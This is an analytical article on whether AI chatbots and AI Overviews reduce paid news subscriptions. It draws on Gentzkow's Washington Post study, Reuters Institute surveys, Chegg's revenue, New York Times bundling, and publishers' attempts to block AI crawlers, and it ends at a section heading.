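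It is too early to know how many of The Verge's registered readers will pay. In the New York Times app study, the new limits raised the probability of subscribing by 8 percentage points among registered readers who tried to read more than their free allowance. But people who register are often keen readers already, so making everyone register may not have the same effect.

Newsletters serve a similar purpose. The podcast company Goalhanger is investing in them because the platforms that carry its shows tell it little about its audience, according to *AI Search Is Costing Publishers Traffic and Revenue, Newsletter Warns* (2026). *Publishers rethink audience engagement as referral traffic falls* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that speakers at a London media conference also recommended newsletters, along with AI tools and journalism led by individual creators. These accounts describe what publishers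 plan to do and give no figures for the subscriptions that followed.

*Le Monde* is redesigning its app, and it also reaches readers through AI assistants under agreements that let OpenAI, Perplexity and Meta use its articles in answers. Dreyfus argues that the assistants show only a small extract, which leaves people wanting the full story. His conversion figures are the only reported result of this approach, and they don't show how many people read an answer and never clicked.

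There is better evidence that direct contact helps keep existing subscribers. *Spillovers from Online Engagement* (Pattabhiramaiah, Overby and Xu, 2022) studied a large North American daily that gave print subscribers free access to its website. Georgia Tech reports that the access improved retention among subscribers who activated it.

Small changes in churn can make a large difference. The first hypothetical newspaper could make up its entire direct loss by lowering monthly churn from 3% to about 2.8%. The second would need to lower its churn to about 2.2%, which is much harder.

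Direct contact cannot fully replace search, however, because a publisher can only register people who have already found it. If fewer people arrive through Google, fewer will see the registration wall or the newsletter form.

### Why nobody has measured AI's effect on subscriptions

Agarwal and Sen, and Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, estimated the causal effect of AI Overviews on clicks and visits, not on subscriptions. The browser experiment would need far more participants to measure an effect on subscriptions. On searches that produced an overview, participants who saw it made about seven fewer clicks each over two weeks, or roughly 2,800 fewer for a group of about 400 people. Even if all of those clicks had gone to a paid newspaper, they would have produced only one or two subscriptions at the invented search conversion rate of 0.05%.

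A longer experiment would also have to follow people who find a newspaper through search now and subscribe a year or more later. Publishers' records could be more useful. A researcher could compare sign-ups that began with science searches, where Google often shows overviews, with sign-ups that began with political searches, where it shows them less often. But publishers guard these records closely. The newspaper that supplied data to Martin and colleagues required them to withhold its name and subscription numbers.

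## What readers pay for, and how much of it a chatbot can replace

Publishers could lose subscriptions to AI even if it diverted no visits from their sites. A subscriber with a good AI assistant may still like the newspaper but decide it no longer adds enough to justify the price. The decision depends on what the subscriber was paying for. An assistant can supply widely reported facts, general advice and recipes, but not information that nobody has published.

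Most people who get news from chatbots also use other sources, but an older study of the *Washington Post* shows why publishers may still have reason to worry. The evidence covers readers, revenue and the reasons people give for paying, but none of it directly measures AI's effect on news subscriptions.

### Substitutes that look like complements

Two products are substitutes if a higher price for one leads people to buy more of the other, as with butter and margarine. They are complements if it leads people to buy less of the other, as with printers and ink. Someone can own both products in either case, so owning both is weak evidence of whether they are substitutes or complements.

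Gentzkow (2006), in *Valuing New Goods in a Model with Complementarities*, expresses the distinction as a difference between two differences. For a newspaper and a chatbot, it is:

interaction = (value of both − value of the chatbot alone) − (value of the newspaper alone − value of neither)

The first bracket is what the newspaper adds for someone with the chatbot, and the second is what it adds for someone without it. A negative result means the two are substitutes. Suppose a reader values the newspaper alone at $20 a month, a free chatbot alone at $15, and both together at $28. The newspaper adds $13 with the chatbot and $20 without it, so the interaction is −$7. The reader would keep the subscription at $12 a month but cancel if the price rose to $14. A chatbot can therefore limit what a publisher can charge even before it reduces the number of subscribers.

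Surveys rarely reveal these values. They show which products people use, and people who love news tend to use more of all of them. The table describes 1,000 invented people.

| | Chatbot users | Subscribers among them | Non-users | Subscribers among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keen news readers | 100 | 50 (50%) | 100 | 60 (60%) |
| Everyone else | 40 | 2 (5%) | 760 | 76 (10%) |
| Total | 140 | 52 (37%) | 860 | 136 (16%) |

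Chatbot users overall are more than twice as likely to subscribe as non-users, but they are less likely to subscribe than non-users both among keen readers and among everyone else. If chatbot use causes the lower rates within these two groups, publishers have lost 12 of the 200 subscriptions they would otherwise have had.

### The Washington Post in print and online

Gentzkow faced this problem with the *Washington Post* and its free website, using a survey of 16,179 adults in the Washington area from March 2000 to February 2003. The printed paper had 1.8 million readers a day and the website 406,000. Website readers were more likely than other people to read the printed paper. A model that ignored differences in taste implied that the website was adding $10.5 million a year to the printed paper's profits.

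When Gentzkow controlled for age, education, income, politics and other characteristics recorded in the survey, about two-thirds of the correlation between online and print reading disappeared. The rest could reflect a taste for news that the survey didn't measure. He therefore used factors that make a website easier to read without making print more appealing: internet access at work, use of the internet for work or study, and a fast connection at home. This comparison reversed the result and showed that reading online made people less likely to read the printed paper.

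The survey also asked what people had read in the past 24 hours and over the past five weekdays, which provided a second way to separate a taste for news from substitution between editions. Someone who finds two editions more useful together will read both on some days and neither on others. A news lover who treats them as substitutes will also read both over a week, but more often on different days.

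With all this information in the model, Gentzkow estimated that the website reduced print readership by 27,000 a day, or 1.5%, and cost $5.5 million a year in print profits. The print edition lost about one reader for every 15 people who read the website. The *Post*'s print readership began to fall two years before the website opened, and its subscription price rose several times during the decline, so a simple comparison of the two readerships over time would have overstated the loss, at one print reader for every four website readers.

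These figures count readers, not subscriptions, and several people may read one copy. The method also assumes that people with internet access at work have no hidden difference in their taste for print. When Gentzkow checked this by adding more detail about people's jobs, the estimated effect became slightly stronger.

The *Post* could afford the loss because it owned the website, which brought in $33.2 million a year. When a chatbot replaces a newspaper, the AI company keeps the income unless it has agreed to share it.

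### The reasons people give for paying

The *Digital News Report 2026*, an annual survey by the Reuters Institute at the University of Oxford, asked people who pay for online news why they pay. The most common reason was to get useful content they could not get any other way. The second most common was to support journalism because it is important to society, and 46% gave at least one such social or values-based reason.

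The answers vary widely between countries. In Finland, 86% of payers cited at least one direct benefit to themselves, and 52% said they paid for content they could not find elsewhere. In Canada, 63% cited a social reason, nearly twice the Finnish share, and Canadian payers were also the most likely to donate. The Reuters Institute suggests that Finns, who are about twice as likely to pay, treat payment as a habit and describe it in practical terms, while Canadians make a more deliberate choice.

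In Spain, 77% of people who pay for news cited direct benefits and 38% cited social reasons, according to the University of Navarra. Useful content unavailable elsewhere and content people enjoy as a pastime tied at 29%, so entertainment can matter as much as exclusive information.

Judging by these answers, a Finnish publisher looks more exposed to chatbots than a Canadian one, because its subscribers pay for something they use. But subscribers' views of what is available elsewhere can change even if the newspaper doesn't. Someone who pays for clear explanations of tax changes might truthfully have said in 2022 that no other source offered them, but might not say so now. People also don't always act on the reasons they give. A subscriber who wants to support journalism may still cancel when the introductory price ends.

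### What is in a subscription

**Breaking facts** such as an election result or a rail strike were free on many websites long before chatbots, so few people can have been paying for them alone. An assistant delivers them faster and answers follow-up questions, but its weakness is reliability. Xu and colleagues found that the cited pages did not support about one claim in nine in AI Overviews. An overview made about 13 claims on average, so there was more than one unsupported claim per overview and one outright conflict with a source for every two overviews.

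Those errors may be concentrated in a minority of overviews, and the test measured only whether an answer matched its sources, which may have been wrong. An overview may be good enough for someone who wants to know whether the trains are running, but someone about to sell shares or challenge a planning decision has more reason to pay for a publication whose editors check stories before they appear and correct mistakes afterwards.

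Exclusive reporting is harder to replace. An assistant can read a council's published accounts faster than a reporter and may notice something odd in them, but it doesn't attend trials or have a former employee who trusts it with an unpublished memo. It normally can't read the finished story behind a paywall either, though it can pick up the main facts once free sites repeat them. The subscriber still gets the evidence, the detail and a head start, though an hour's head start that can be worth a lot to an investor is worth almost nothing to most other readers.

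For analysis, an assistant has an advantage over any article because it can explain an interest rate rise to a student or an accountant in as much detail as each wants, and keep answering questions. But a good columnist offers a judgement informed by private conversations, and readers can check the columnist's past record when deciding whether to trust it. So a newspaper that mostly publishes unsigned background explainers is more vulnerable to chatbots than one with writers people follow by name.

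Advice, recipes and reviews matter to subscriptions as well as news. According to the Reuters Institute, only 12% of *New York Times* subscribers paid for news alone at the end of 2025, down from 17% a year earlier, and most had a bundle that included extras such as cooking and puzzles. A chatbot can suggest a dinner from whatever is in the fridge, which a recipe archive can't easily do. It hasn't cooked the dish, tried the pushchair or eaten at the restaurant, but it can summarise other people's tests for free. A publisher that pays for testing may therefore find it hard to charge for the results.

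An AI assistant can generate as many puzzles as anyone wants, but they can only partly replace a well-known daily puzzle. Part of that puzzle's appeal is that friends and relatives are doing the same one.

Some people subscribe because a newspaper is part of who they are. Gentzkow notes that when two Washington newspapers closed, in 1973 and 1981, fewer than half of their readers appear to have moved to a surviving one. This hints at how strong the attachment can be. If another newspaper could not replace what those readers had lost, a chatbot might not either. Readers may be attached to individual writers in a similar way, and 29% of Canadians who pay for news pay an individual creator or commentator.

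People who subscribe to support journalism want to help fund it, and a chatbot can't replace that. Chatbots could strengthen this motive by making these readers worry about who will pay reporters. But they could also lead them to open the paper less often, and an unused subscription is an obvious one to cancel when money is short.

### Who asks chatbots for news

About 10% of respondents in the *Digital News Report 2026* had used a chatbot for news in the past week, up from 7% a year earlier. Only 1% called AI their main source of news. Amy Ross Arguedas, one of the report's co-authors, says in the Reuters Institute's *Our podcast* (2026) that the users are mostly keen news readers, which she attributes to the effort of opening a chatbot and typing a question. Use is highest among the youngest adults, but it grew faster among people aged 25 to 44.

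About four in ten users ask follow-up questions about the news, and this is the most common use in 33 of 45 countries. Around a third ask for the latest news, and similar shares ask for a summary, a simpler version or help judging a source. In South Korea and Taiwan, where many people are used to aggregators, the most common use is asking for the latest news, while in Britain and Canada it is asking for summaries.

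Arguedas calls this use complementary, meaning that people use chatbots alongside other sources. The 2026 report draws a similar conclusion about online news creators, because people who follow them are more likely than average to use established news sites. But using two sources together doesn't show that they are complements in the economist's sense. Readers of the *Post*'s website were also more likely to read the printed paper, even though the website was taking print readers away.

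The survey found that people in Britain who pay for news also use the BBC, which has no paywall, more than the typical person does. This shows how strongly a taste for news links the use of paid and free news. It is not evidence that free BBC news leads people to buy newspaper subscriptions.

Surveys are also limited because, as Arguedas points out, people may forget what they did or give the answer that sounds better. Only 4% of respondents said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the underlying source, compared with 19% for search engines and 17% for social media. That gap mostly reflects how few people use chatbots for news, so it can't show whether a chatbot user is less likely to click than a search user.

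To test whether chatbots replace subscriptions, a researcher would need something like Gentzkow's internet connections at work, which made one product easier to use without changing people's interest in news. Paid AI assistants that some employers give their staff are one possibility. If those employees cancelled newspapers more often than similar people at other firms, that would be evidence of substitution, but the researcher would still have to rule out that such employers attract a different kind of reader.

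### Chegg and the price of an answer

The American company Chegg sells students subscriptions to worked answers for textbook and homework questions. ChatGPT, released in late November 2022, could soon answer many of the same questions for free. The table shows Chegg's revenue, as reported in the accounts listed in edgar.tools' *CHEGG, INC*.

| Year | Revenue | Change on the year before |
|---|---|---|
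| 2021 | $776 million | |
| 2022 | $767 million | −1% |
| 2023 | $716 million | −7% |
| 2024 | $618 million | −14% |
| 2025 | $377 million | −39% |

Chegg's revenue kept falling in 2026. It was $46.5 million in the third quarter, 40% lower than a year earlier, and the company expected $38 million to $40 million in the fourth, according to EconoTimes' *Chegg Projects Fourth-Quarter Revenue of $38 Million to $40 Million* (2026). At the projected fourth-quarter rate, Chegg's annual revenue would be about a fifth of what it was in 2021.

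These totals also include advertising and courses in languages and job skills, which held up much better. Chegg reported that course revenue fell by 7% in 2025, to $68.7 million. Revenue from the rest of the business fell by about 43%. Course revenue may have declined less because courses offer structure and practice as well as answers.

In late 2025, Chegg said that reduced traffic had cut its subscriber numbers, subscription revenue and advertising income. The timing fits, since the steepest fall came after AI Overviews arrived in May 2024. But Chegg's explanation does not distinguish between two reasons traffic can fall. A student may search for a homework problem and find the answer on Google's page, or may stop searching because they now usually ask ChatGPT. In the second case, the student has replaced Chegg's product with ChatGPT, and better search rankings would not bring the subscription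 back.

ChatGPT can't have caused the small fall in 2022, when it was available for only a month. Students were returning to classrooms after the pandemic, which had given online study help an unusual boost, and that return may also explain some of the later decline. Chegg also cut costs and shifted its focus to courses, so by 2026 it was investing less in the shrinking business. Even so, the loss of half its revenue in three years is hard to explain without AI.

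Like study-help companies, news publishers have large archives of answers, reach many people through search engines, and charge for access to text that is easy to copy. Chegg's experience should worry a newspaper that gets most of its subscriptions from guides to pensions or school admissions.

The biggest difference between Chegg and news is that a chatbot can solve a chemistry problem from the question and some general knowledge, but it can't work out what a witness said in court yesterday that way. Also, few students subscribe to Chegg out of loyalty or to support a cause, as some news readers do.

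Chegg's subscribers also leave sooner, because terms end and students graduate. When churn is high, a fall in sign-ups reduces the number of subscribers quickly. If a newspaper loses 3% of its subscribers a month and a study service loses 15%, a 40% fall in new subscriptions would leave the newspaper with 12% fewer subscribers after a year and the study service with 34% fewer. Both would eventually lose 40%. Part of the contrast between Chegg and the news business could therefore be that losses take longer to show in news.

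### A supplement for subscribers, or a substitute for future ones

Chatbots may supplement paid news. People who use them for news are interested in news, rarely rely on AI alone, and most commonly ask follow-up questions, which often means they have already read or heard something. A better assistant could also make a subscription more useful. A subscriber can open a long investigation and ask the assistant to explain the legal background or compare the article with last year's accounts, while someone without a subscription has no article to ask about. The newspaper and the chatbot would then be complements in the strict sense, because the newspaper adds more value with the chatbot than without it.

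Publishers can also take some comfort from where chatbot use for news is growing. It has grown less in northern Europe, where Norway and Sweden have the highest shares of people who pay for news, than in parts of Asia and Latin America. In Britain it is only 4%. But because several of the strongest subscription markets have had little exposure to chatbots, their stability so far is weak evidence that subscriptions can withstand them.

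The opposing case is about people who have not subscribed yet. The heaviest users of AI assistants are young, and many would not pay for a newspaper at that age anyway. If they get used to asking an assistant, they may never develop the habit that leads to a subscription at 35. Because they have no subscriptions to cancel, the loss would show up only years later, when it would be hard to separate from the effects of other changes.

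The enthusiasm of current users does not protect publishers either. Arguedas argues that some of chatbots' early effects may be stronger among people closely connected to news, because chatbots caught on with them first. These people are also the most likely to pay. A small effect in the early years can also grow. Gentzkow's 1.5% is from a time when many homes still had slow internet connections and nobody read the news on a smartphone. Chegg lost 7% of its revenue in ChatGPT's first full year and 39% in the third.

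For people who already subscribe, the view that chatbots supplement paid news fits the evidence better than the view that they replace it, since few subscribers seem to have replaced their news reading with a chatbot. For young people who have never paid for news, substitution is at least as plausible. Publishers could learn more by following the same group of 20-year-olds for a decade than by asking current subscribers whether they use ChatGPT.

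### One household budget

An AI subscription could also displace a newspaper simply because it costs money. Gentzkow's model leaves this out by assuming that spending on one product does not affect how much people want the other. That assumption is reasonable for a daily paper and a free website, but less safe for a household that already pays for video, music and news every month and is considering a paid AI assistant.

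Suppose a household will spend up to $55 a month on digital subscriptions. It pays $20 for video that it values at $28, $12 for music that it values at $25, and $15 for a newspaper that it values at $25. It then adds an AI assistant for $20, which brings the total to $67, so it has to cancel something. If the assistant replaced none of what the newspaper provides, the household would cancel video, which gives it the least value beyond its price. But if the assistant replaces $7 of the newspaper's value, the newspaper is worth $18, only $3 more than it costs, and the household cancels that instead, although it would have kept the newspaper if it had no spending limit.

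No one knows how often this happens. People who use a free chatbot, or one that their employer pays for, don't face the choice. Others may pay for an assistant with money they used to spend on software or study help. The share of people paying for online news in 20 countries fell from 18% to 17% between 2025 and 2026, so a large effect so far is unlikely. However, a household that dropped its second newspaper would still count as paying.

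Publishers and AI companies could also avoid the conflict by selling their products together. In France, many people with access to paid news already get it through another subscription, such as a broadband contract. A newspaper included with an AI assistant would no longer compete with it for the same $20, but the household would then be the AI company's customer.

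## Why some publishers gain subscribers while the paying public does not grow

The New York Times had 12.8 million digital subscribers in mid-2026, 52% more than four years earlier, according to the company's figures in PPC Land's *New York Times digital ad revenue gains 20.7% to $114 million* (2026). Yet in many countries the share of people who pay for online news has hardly changed in recent years. Both can happen at once because news costs a lot to produce and very little to supply to one more subscriber, so a publisher with many subscribers can afford to offer more than its rivals. Surveys and company accounts are better evidence on subscriptions than traffic figures because they record payment itself, but they provide little evidence about causes.

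### One person in six pays

In early 2026, 17% of people across 20 of the richer countries in the *Digital News Report* said they had paid for online news in the past year, compared with 18% a year earlier. The figure includes donations and one-off payments as well as subscriptions. *Publishing trends for 2026* (Tobitt, 2026) gives 40% for Norway and 32% for Sweden, while most other countries fall between 10% and 20%. Britain, France, Germany and Canada are all near 10%. Richard Fletcher, who co-wrote the survey report, said on the Reuters Institute's podcast that the share paying in many of these countries had not really changed in the last few years.

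Meanwhile, publishers have fewer likely subscribers to recruit. Across all the countries surveyed, the share of people who get news from publishers' own websites and apps fell from 63% in 2021 to 51% in 2026. The most committed readers, whom the Reuters Institute calls news lovers, fell from 29% of respondents to 22%. The report gives this decline in visitors as one reason payment for news has stagnated.

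Fletcher thinks payment may have reached a ceiling, but that ceiling seems to differ greatly between countries, judging by the Nordic figures. Ireland and Australia have also moved well above the usual range. In Ireland, where all four major quality newspapers have introduced paywalls over the past decade, 22% of people now pay, 10 points more than in 2020. In Australia, the share has risen by 9 points to 23%.

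The US figure went the other way, falling four points in one year to 16%. The survey covered nearly 100,000 people in 48 countries, about 2,000 in each. With random samples of that size, chance alone would rarely produce a change of more than about 2.5 points. But the survey fills quotas with people who answer online rather than drawing random samples, and one year's change is weak evidence of a trend. Chatbots probably did not cause the fall, since 6% of Americans used them for news in both years, though that figure may miss people who read AI Overviews.

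### Why the largest publisher can keep growing

A publisher's profit from subscriptions is roughly:

profit = subscribers × (price − cost of serving each one) − cost of the newsroom

According to The New York Times Company's *2025 Annual Report*, the Times averaged about 1.2 million more digital subscribers in 2025 than in 2024, and its digital subscription revenue rose by $179.8 million, partly because of higher prices. The cost of serving subscribers and delivering digital content rose by $20.8 million. Even if the additional subscribers caused that entire increase, each cost the company less than $18 for the year. The company also spent $48.7 million more on journalism, and its operating profit still rose by $80.5 million.

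Finding subscribers is more expensive than serving them. The Times spent $151.6 million promoting its subscriptions in 2025, or about $108 per net new digital subscriber. It spent less per sign-up, because many new subscribers replaced people who had cancelled. Still, only a large publisher can spread the cost of a national advertising campaign over enough subscribers to make it worthwhile.

The Times employs more than 3,000 people in its journalism operations, roughly one for every 4,200 subscribers. At that ratio, a regional paper with 40,000 subscribers would employ nine or ten, too few to cover a region's courts, councils, schools and sports teams. The paper therefore has to employ more journalists per subscriber, which leaves less money for apps, marketing or price cuts.

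In print, delivery costs limited how far a large paper could spread, which gave regional papers some protection. Online, a subscriber in Ohio or Dublin costs the Times almost the same to serve as one in Manhattan, and about 26% of its digital subscriptions are international. A regional paper can sell only to people interested in its region. If the region has 400,000 households and a tenth of them subscribe, the paper has 40,000 subscribers and can double only by persuading another 40,000 households. The Times gained ten times that many subscribers in one quarter of 2026.

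Large publishers also depend less on other companies to introduce them to readers. The Times offers some free articles to people who register, sends newsletters to millions of inboxes, and keeps the word games Wordle and Connections free to bring people to its app every day. Some of those people subscribe later. The company still told investors that services that keep users on their own pages had already reduced its traffic and audience, and that it expected this to continue. Its subscriber total grew anyway, so search traffic cannot have been its only important source of new subscribers.

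AI answers could therefore concentrate subscriptions among well-known publishers without reducing the number of people who pay. Someone who already knows the Times can open its app without Google, but a reader who has never heard of a small regional paper usually needs a link to find it. Chartbeat's finding that small sites lost a much larger share of their search traffic than large ones is consistent with this, although it concerns visits rather than subscriptions.

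### Two readers and two products

Publishers with several products can also sell them as a bundle, one subscription that covers them all. Suppose two people value a publisher's news and games as follows, in dollars a month.

| | News | Games | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | $12 | $3 | $15 |
| Ben | $4 | $11 | $15 |

If the publisher sells the products separately, its best price for news is $12, which only Ana pays. A price of $4 would attract both readers but bring in only $8. By the same reasoning, it charges $11 for games, and only Ben buys them. The publisher earns $23 in total, and each reader has one product.

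A bundle at $15 attracts both readers and brings in $30. Each reader gets a second product, and the publisher earns $7 more, because letting Ana play an existing game costs almost nothing. The gain comes from their opposite tastes. If Ana valued news at $12 and games at $11 while Ben valued them at $4 and $3, the publisher could earn no more from a bundle than from separate sales.

A bundle only partly protects a publisher from AI. In the same example, if a chatbot reduces the value Ana places on news from $12 to $7, the bundle is worth only $10 to her, so she cancels at $15. The publisher can cut the price to $10 for both readers and take $20, or it can keep the bundle at $15 for Ben, offer Ana news alone at $7, and take $22. The second option also earns more than selling the products only separately, which would bring in $19, but it still leaves the publisher $8 short of its original $30.

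A newspaper that offers only news cannot use this strategy unless it also pays for recipes, games or sports coverage, which have large fixed costs. The Athletic, the sports publication in the Times's bundle, has a newsroom of 550 people. A small paper could instead share a bundle with other publishers, but they would have to agree on how to divide the income.

### What Times subscribers buy

The company's accounts for the end of 2025 contain the last published breakdown of its digital subscribers. Some totals differ slightly because of rounding.

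| What they subscribe to | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | Change | Revenue per subscriber every 28 days, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bundle or several products | 5.44 million | 6.48 million | +1.04 million | $12.67 |
| News only | 1.93 million | 1.47 million | −0.46 million | $12.57 |
| One other product | 3.45 million | 4.27 million | +0.82 million | $3.47 |
| All digital subscribers | 10.82 million | 12.21 million | +1.39 million | $9.68 |

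People who subscribed to a single product other than news, such as Games, Cooking or The Athletic, accounted for almost 60% of the net growth. The number who subscribed only to news fell by nearly a quarter. Many of them may have moved to the bundle, though the company doesn't publish how many did. It promotes the bundle heavily, and the bundle brought in only ten cents more per subscriber.

Most of the revenue growth came from bundles. Revenue from bundles and multiple products rose by $223.3 million in 2025, while revenue from other single products rose by $22.9 million and news-only revenue fell by $66.4 million. A crossword subscriber counts as much toward the subscriber total as a bundle subscriber, but brings in little more than a quarter of the revenue.

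The New York Times put The Mini, a small daily crossword, behind its paywall in the third quarter of 2025, which probably contributed to a large part of that quarter's subscriber growth. Of the 460,000 digital subscribers added that quarter, 330,000 came from the increase in people with one non-news product.

The total is also only an approximate count of people. The company counts a family subscription as two subscribers and estimates how many subscribers companies and universities have from the value of their contracts. At the end of 2025, the additional family members made up less than 3% of digital subscribers, and group subscribers made up about 6%.

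Growth continued in 2026 but was uneven. The Times added 310,000 digital subscribers in the first quarter and 280,000 in the second. It also forecast slower growth in subscription revenue, and its shares fell (Katz, 2026, *New York Times Down 7.5% After Warning Subscription Revenue Will Slow*). In the third quarter it added 420,000, bringing its total to 13.76 million, including print subscribers.

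Digital subscription revenue in that quarter rose 14.6% from a year earlier, according to Katz. The number of digital subscribers rose 12.4%, so most of the revenue increase came from more subscribers, not higher revenue per subscriber. Prices do rise when introductory offers end, and the company has raised the price for some long-standing bundle subscribers from $25 to $30.

The New York Times stopped publishing its breakdown of what subscribers buy after the fourth quarter of 2025, so outsiders can't tell what its new subscribers of 2026 bought. Subscription Insider's *NY Times Adds 280,000 Digital-Only Subscribers as Gains Slow* lists other figures missing from the second-quarter results, including how many subscribers each product keeps and how many still pay an introductory price. Without those figures, it is hard to judge how many of the newest subscribers will stay.

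### The Washington Post and other publishers under strain

The *Washington Post* is also a national newspaper with a famous name, but in February 2026 it laid off a third of its staff. The cuts eliminated its sports section, its books coverage and several foreign bureaus, according to Bauder (2026), in *Jeff Bezos’ mass layoffs at the Washington Post*. The paper lost $77 million in 2023 and $100 million in 2024, as Entrepreneur's *The Washington Post Just Laid Off One-Third of Its Staff* reports. In 2025 it lost more than $100 million, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed by a partisan American site in The Western Journal's *GOING BROKE?*

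Matt Murray, the Washington Post's executive editor, gave AI as one reason for the paper's layoffs. Axios' *Washington Post makes sweeping layoffs amid financial distress* (2026) quotes him as saying that visits from unpaid search results had fallen by nearly half in three years, and that AI-generated content was drastically changing what users expect. But *Bezos cuts one-third of Washington Post workforce* (Folkenflik, 2026) reports that he also told staff the paper had not evolved with the times and the changes were overdue.

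AI answers can explain only part of the *Post*'s troubles, which began before Google added AI Overviews to ordinary search. The paper was already losing $77 million a year in 2023, and the three years of falling search traffic began more than a year before the change. AI may have made the later losses worse.

The Washington Post's decline has other explanations. Jeff D'Onofrio, the acting chief executive, blamed the hiring of hundreds of people before the losses began. Costs rose by 16% over five years, while the number of stories fell by 42%. A former editor called the decline "self-inflicted brand destruction". Columbia Journalism Review's *What the Washington Post Cuts Will Do* reports that many people blame Will Lewis, the publisher at the time of the cuts, and that the newsroom had already lost about 400 people in four years.

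The privately owned *Post* does not disclose its revenue, so outsiders can't calculate how much of its loss came from cancelled subscriptions, weaker advertising or higher costs. Both the *Post* and the *Times* had to deal with AI answers and less search traffic, but only the *Times* had a large and growing business in games, recipes and sport. AI alone therefore doesn't determine whether a national newspaper gains or loses money, though the comparison can't show how the *Post* would have done without AI.

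The cuts also affect which kinds of reporting survive. The *Post* planned to focus on national news, features, investigations, and health and wellness, and to reorganise its local section around print subscribers in the Washington area. If other papers made the same choice, they would compete for the same national readers while local coverage shrank.

Dependence on search can also hurt a publication that belongs to a strong company. Wirecutter, the Times's product-review site, earns most of its money from commissions. Owen reports that the site is looking for other income as AI reduces its search traffic, though its commission income still rose in the third quarter of 2026. An independent review site that lost the same traffic would have no Times bundle to support it.

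### Business news and newsletters

Business publishers can charge more than general newspapers because their information may affect an investment or a contract, and an employer often pays the bill. Falling traffic still affects them, though. Programmatic Spain's *Los grandes publishers crecen en ingresos, pero afrontan nuevos retos* reports that News Corp, which owns the *Wall Street Journal*, and the news agency Reuters both increased their revenue in 2026 but expected slower growth as traffic fell and advertisers became more demanding. These results fit the idea that specialist news holds up well, but they are weak evidence about business news subscriptions because they cover whole companies with many sources of income.

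Paid newsletters by individual writers can survive with far fewer subscribers because their fixed costs are so low. A writer with 1,500 subscribers who each pay $80 a year takes in $120,000, which can cover one salary and some expenses. The same sum would pay for only a small part of a newsroom with 50 reporters. A mid-sized newspaper has much higher costs than a newsletter but lacks the millions of subscribers that support the Times.

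More than half of the survey respondents who pay for news still pay a traditional publisher, while Fletcher puts the share who pay an outlet that began online at 10% or 20%. These shares vary widely by country. In Britain, 80% of payers support a traditional publisher, but in France the two shares are close.

Newsletters are also usually sold separately, so they lack the advantages of a bundle. Five of them at $8 a month cost $40, more than many people will spend on news, and the reader has to decide on each one separately. Growth in newsletters could therefore increase the number of publishers funded by readers while doing little for expensive reporting. A commentator can work alone, but a long investigation may need months of reporting and a lawyer before it earns anything.

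### Does the Times prove that the market is safe?

The Times's growth disproves the strong claim that people will stop buying news subscriptions once AI answers are widely available. Its digital subscription revenue rose quickly in 2025 and 2026, while AI Overviews spread and its traffic suffered. This one publisher did very well on total reader revenue, the first of the four tests of whether paid news stays intact.

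The Times's subscriber growth does not show whether the market grew, because only people new to paying for news enlarge the paying public. Some of the added subscribers may have cancelled another newspaper, or kept one and added the Times. Many bought games or recipes and would not say they were paying for news at all.

The American survey is too coarse to show whether many of the Times's new subscribers were paying for news for the first time. The fall of four points in the share of Americans who pay, in a year when the Times gained 1.4 million digital subscribers, seems to suggest that few were. But the United States has more than 260 million adults, so even if every subscriber the Times gained in 2025 had been an American who had never paid for news, the national share would have risen by only about half a point. A survey of 2,000 people could not reliably detect that.

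For the same reason, a flat share doesn't prove that the Times took its subscribers from other papers. It remains possible, because a household that keeps the Times and cancels its regional paper still counts as paying.

Using the Times as the example also makes the market look healthier than it may be. It is the publisher best placed to gain from low costs per subscriber, a worldwide audience and a bundle, so its results are a poor guide to the prospects of a paper with none of these. Ireland and Australia give better reason for optimism because the share of people who pay for news has risen there, not just one company's sales.

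Records of household spending could show where the Times's subscribers came from. A researcher could check whether new Times subscribers cancel another newspaper over the next year more often than similar households that don't subscribe to the Times. If they do, some of the Times's growth would have come from other publishers. If most had never paid for news before, that would be much stronger evidence that the market was growing.

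## Getting paid by AI companies: blocking, licences and the law

A publisher that loses readers to AI answers can try to charge AI companies for its articles, but it must be able to withhold them or persuade a court or government to make the companies pay. Publishers have found it hard to withhold news, and American courts have not yet decided whether AI companies owe publishers money. A few large publishers have signed licences, but the best-documented fee is worth less than 1% of that publisher's revenue. The evidence on blocking covers visits and the licence figures cover company income, so neither shows the effect on subscriptions.

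### What a publisher can withhold

AI companies copy articles to train a model, months before anyone asks it a question. They also retrieve articles when someone asks about a subject, so that the system can answer from current pages. They then display some of the result as a summary, a quotation or a link. A publisher may want to allow one of these uses and refuse another.

For news, retrieval usually matters most. If a paper reports on Tuesday that a hospital will close its maternity ward, the report won't be in the training data of a model that finished training in the spring. For a guide to pensions that changes little from year to year, training alone may be enough.

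Publishers usually refuse AI crawlers (programs that copy web pages automatically) through robots.txt, a file that asks them to leave certain pages alone. A crawler can ignore this request. *IAB AI-CONTROL Workshop Report* (Nottingham and Krishnan, 2026), an account of a meeting of internet engineers, groups robots.txt with terms of service and labels embedded in pages, because all of them only state a preference. Paywalls and the selective blocking of crawlers are active barriers. To block a crawler, the publisher's server recognises it, for example by its internet address, and doesn't send the page. A crawler that passes itself off as an ordinary reader may still get through.

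A hard paywall keeps crawlers out too. A metered paywall is weaker, since a crawler that looks like a new visitor each time never reaches the free-article limit. The New York Times has sued the AI search company Perplexity, alleging that it takes articles from behind the paper's paywall, according to Press Gazette's *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest* (2026).

*AI preferences and opt-out signals*, published by the news media standards body IPTC, reports that 41.3% of the sites it checked tell Common Crawl's crawler not to collect their pages. AI developers have used Common Crawl's public archive of the web for training. But adding a new entry to robots.txt doesn't remove anything from a model that has already been trained on the site.

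### Why one refusal does little

If ten papers report the closure of the maternity ward, a chatbot needs only one of them. Suppose each paper independently has a 75% chance of refusing. The chance that at least one article remains available is:

1 − 0.75ⁿ

Here n is the number of papers with the story. The chance is 25% if only one paper has it, 58% if three do, and 94% if ten do. An exclusive therefore gives a publisher some power to refuse, but only until other sites repeat the main facts, which copyright does not protect.

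This also limits the price. Suppose an AI company would lose $10 million a year without any news from a country, but only $200,000 if just one of that country's ten papers were missing. A paper that negotiates alone can't get more than $200,000. All ten together could ask for up to $10 million, or $1 million each.

David Buttle, a media consultant, told the Reuters Institute that publishers should protect their work as the music industry has. But record companies are in a stronger position, because nobody else can supply a recording that a label withdraws from a streaming service, whereas a rival newspaper can report the same event.

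### What happened to publishers that blocked

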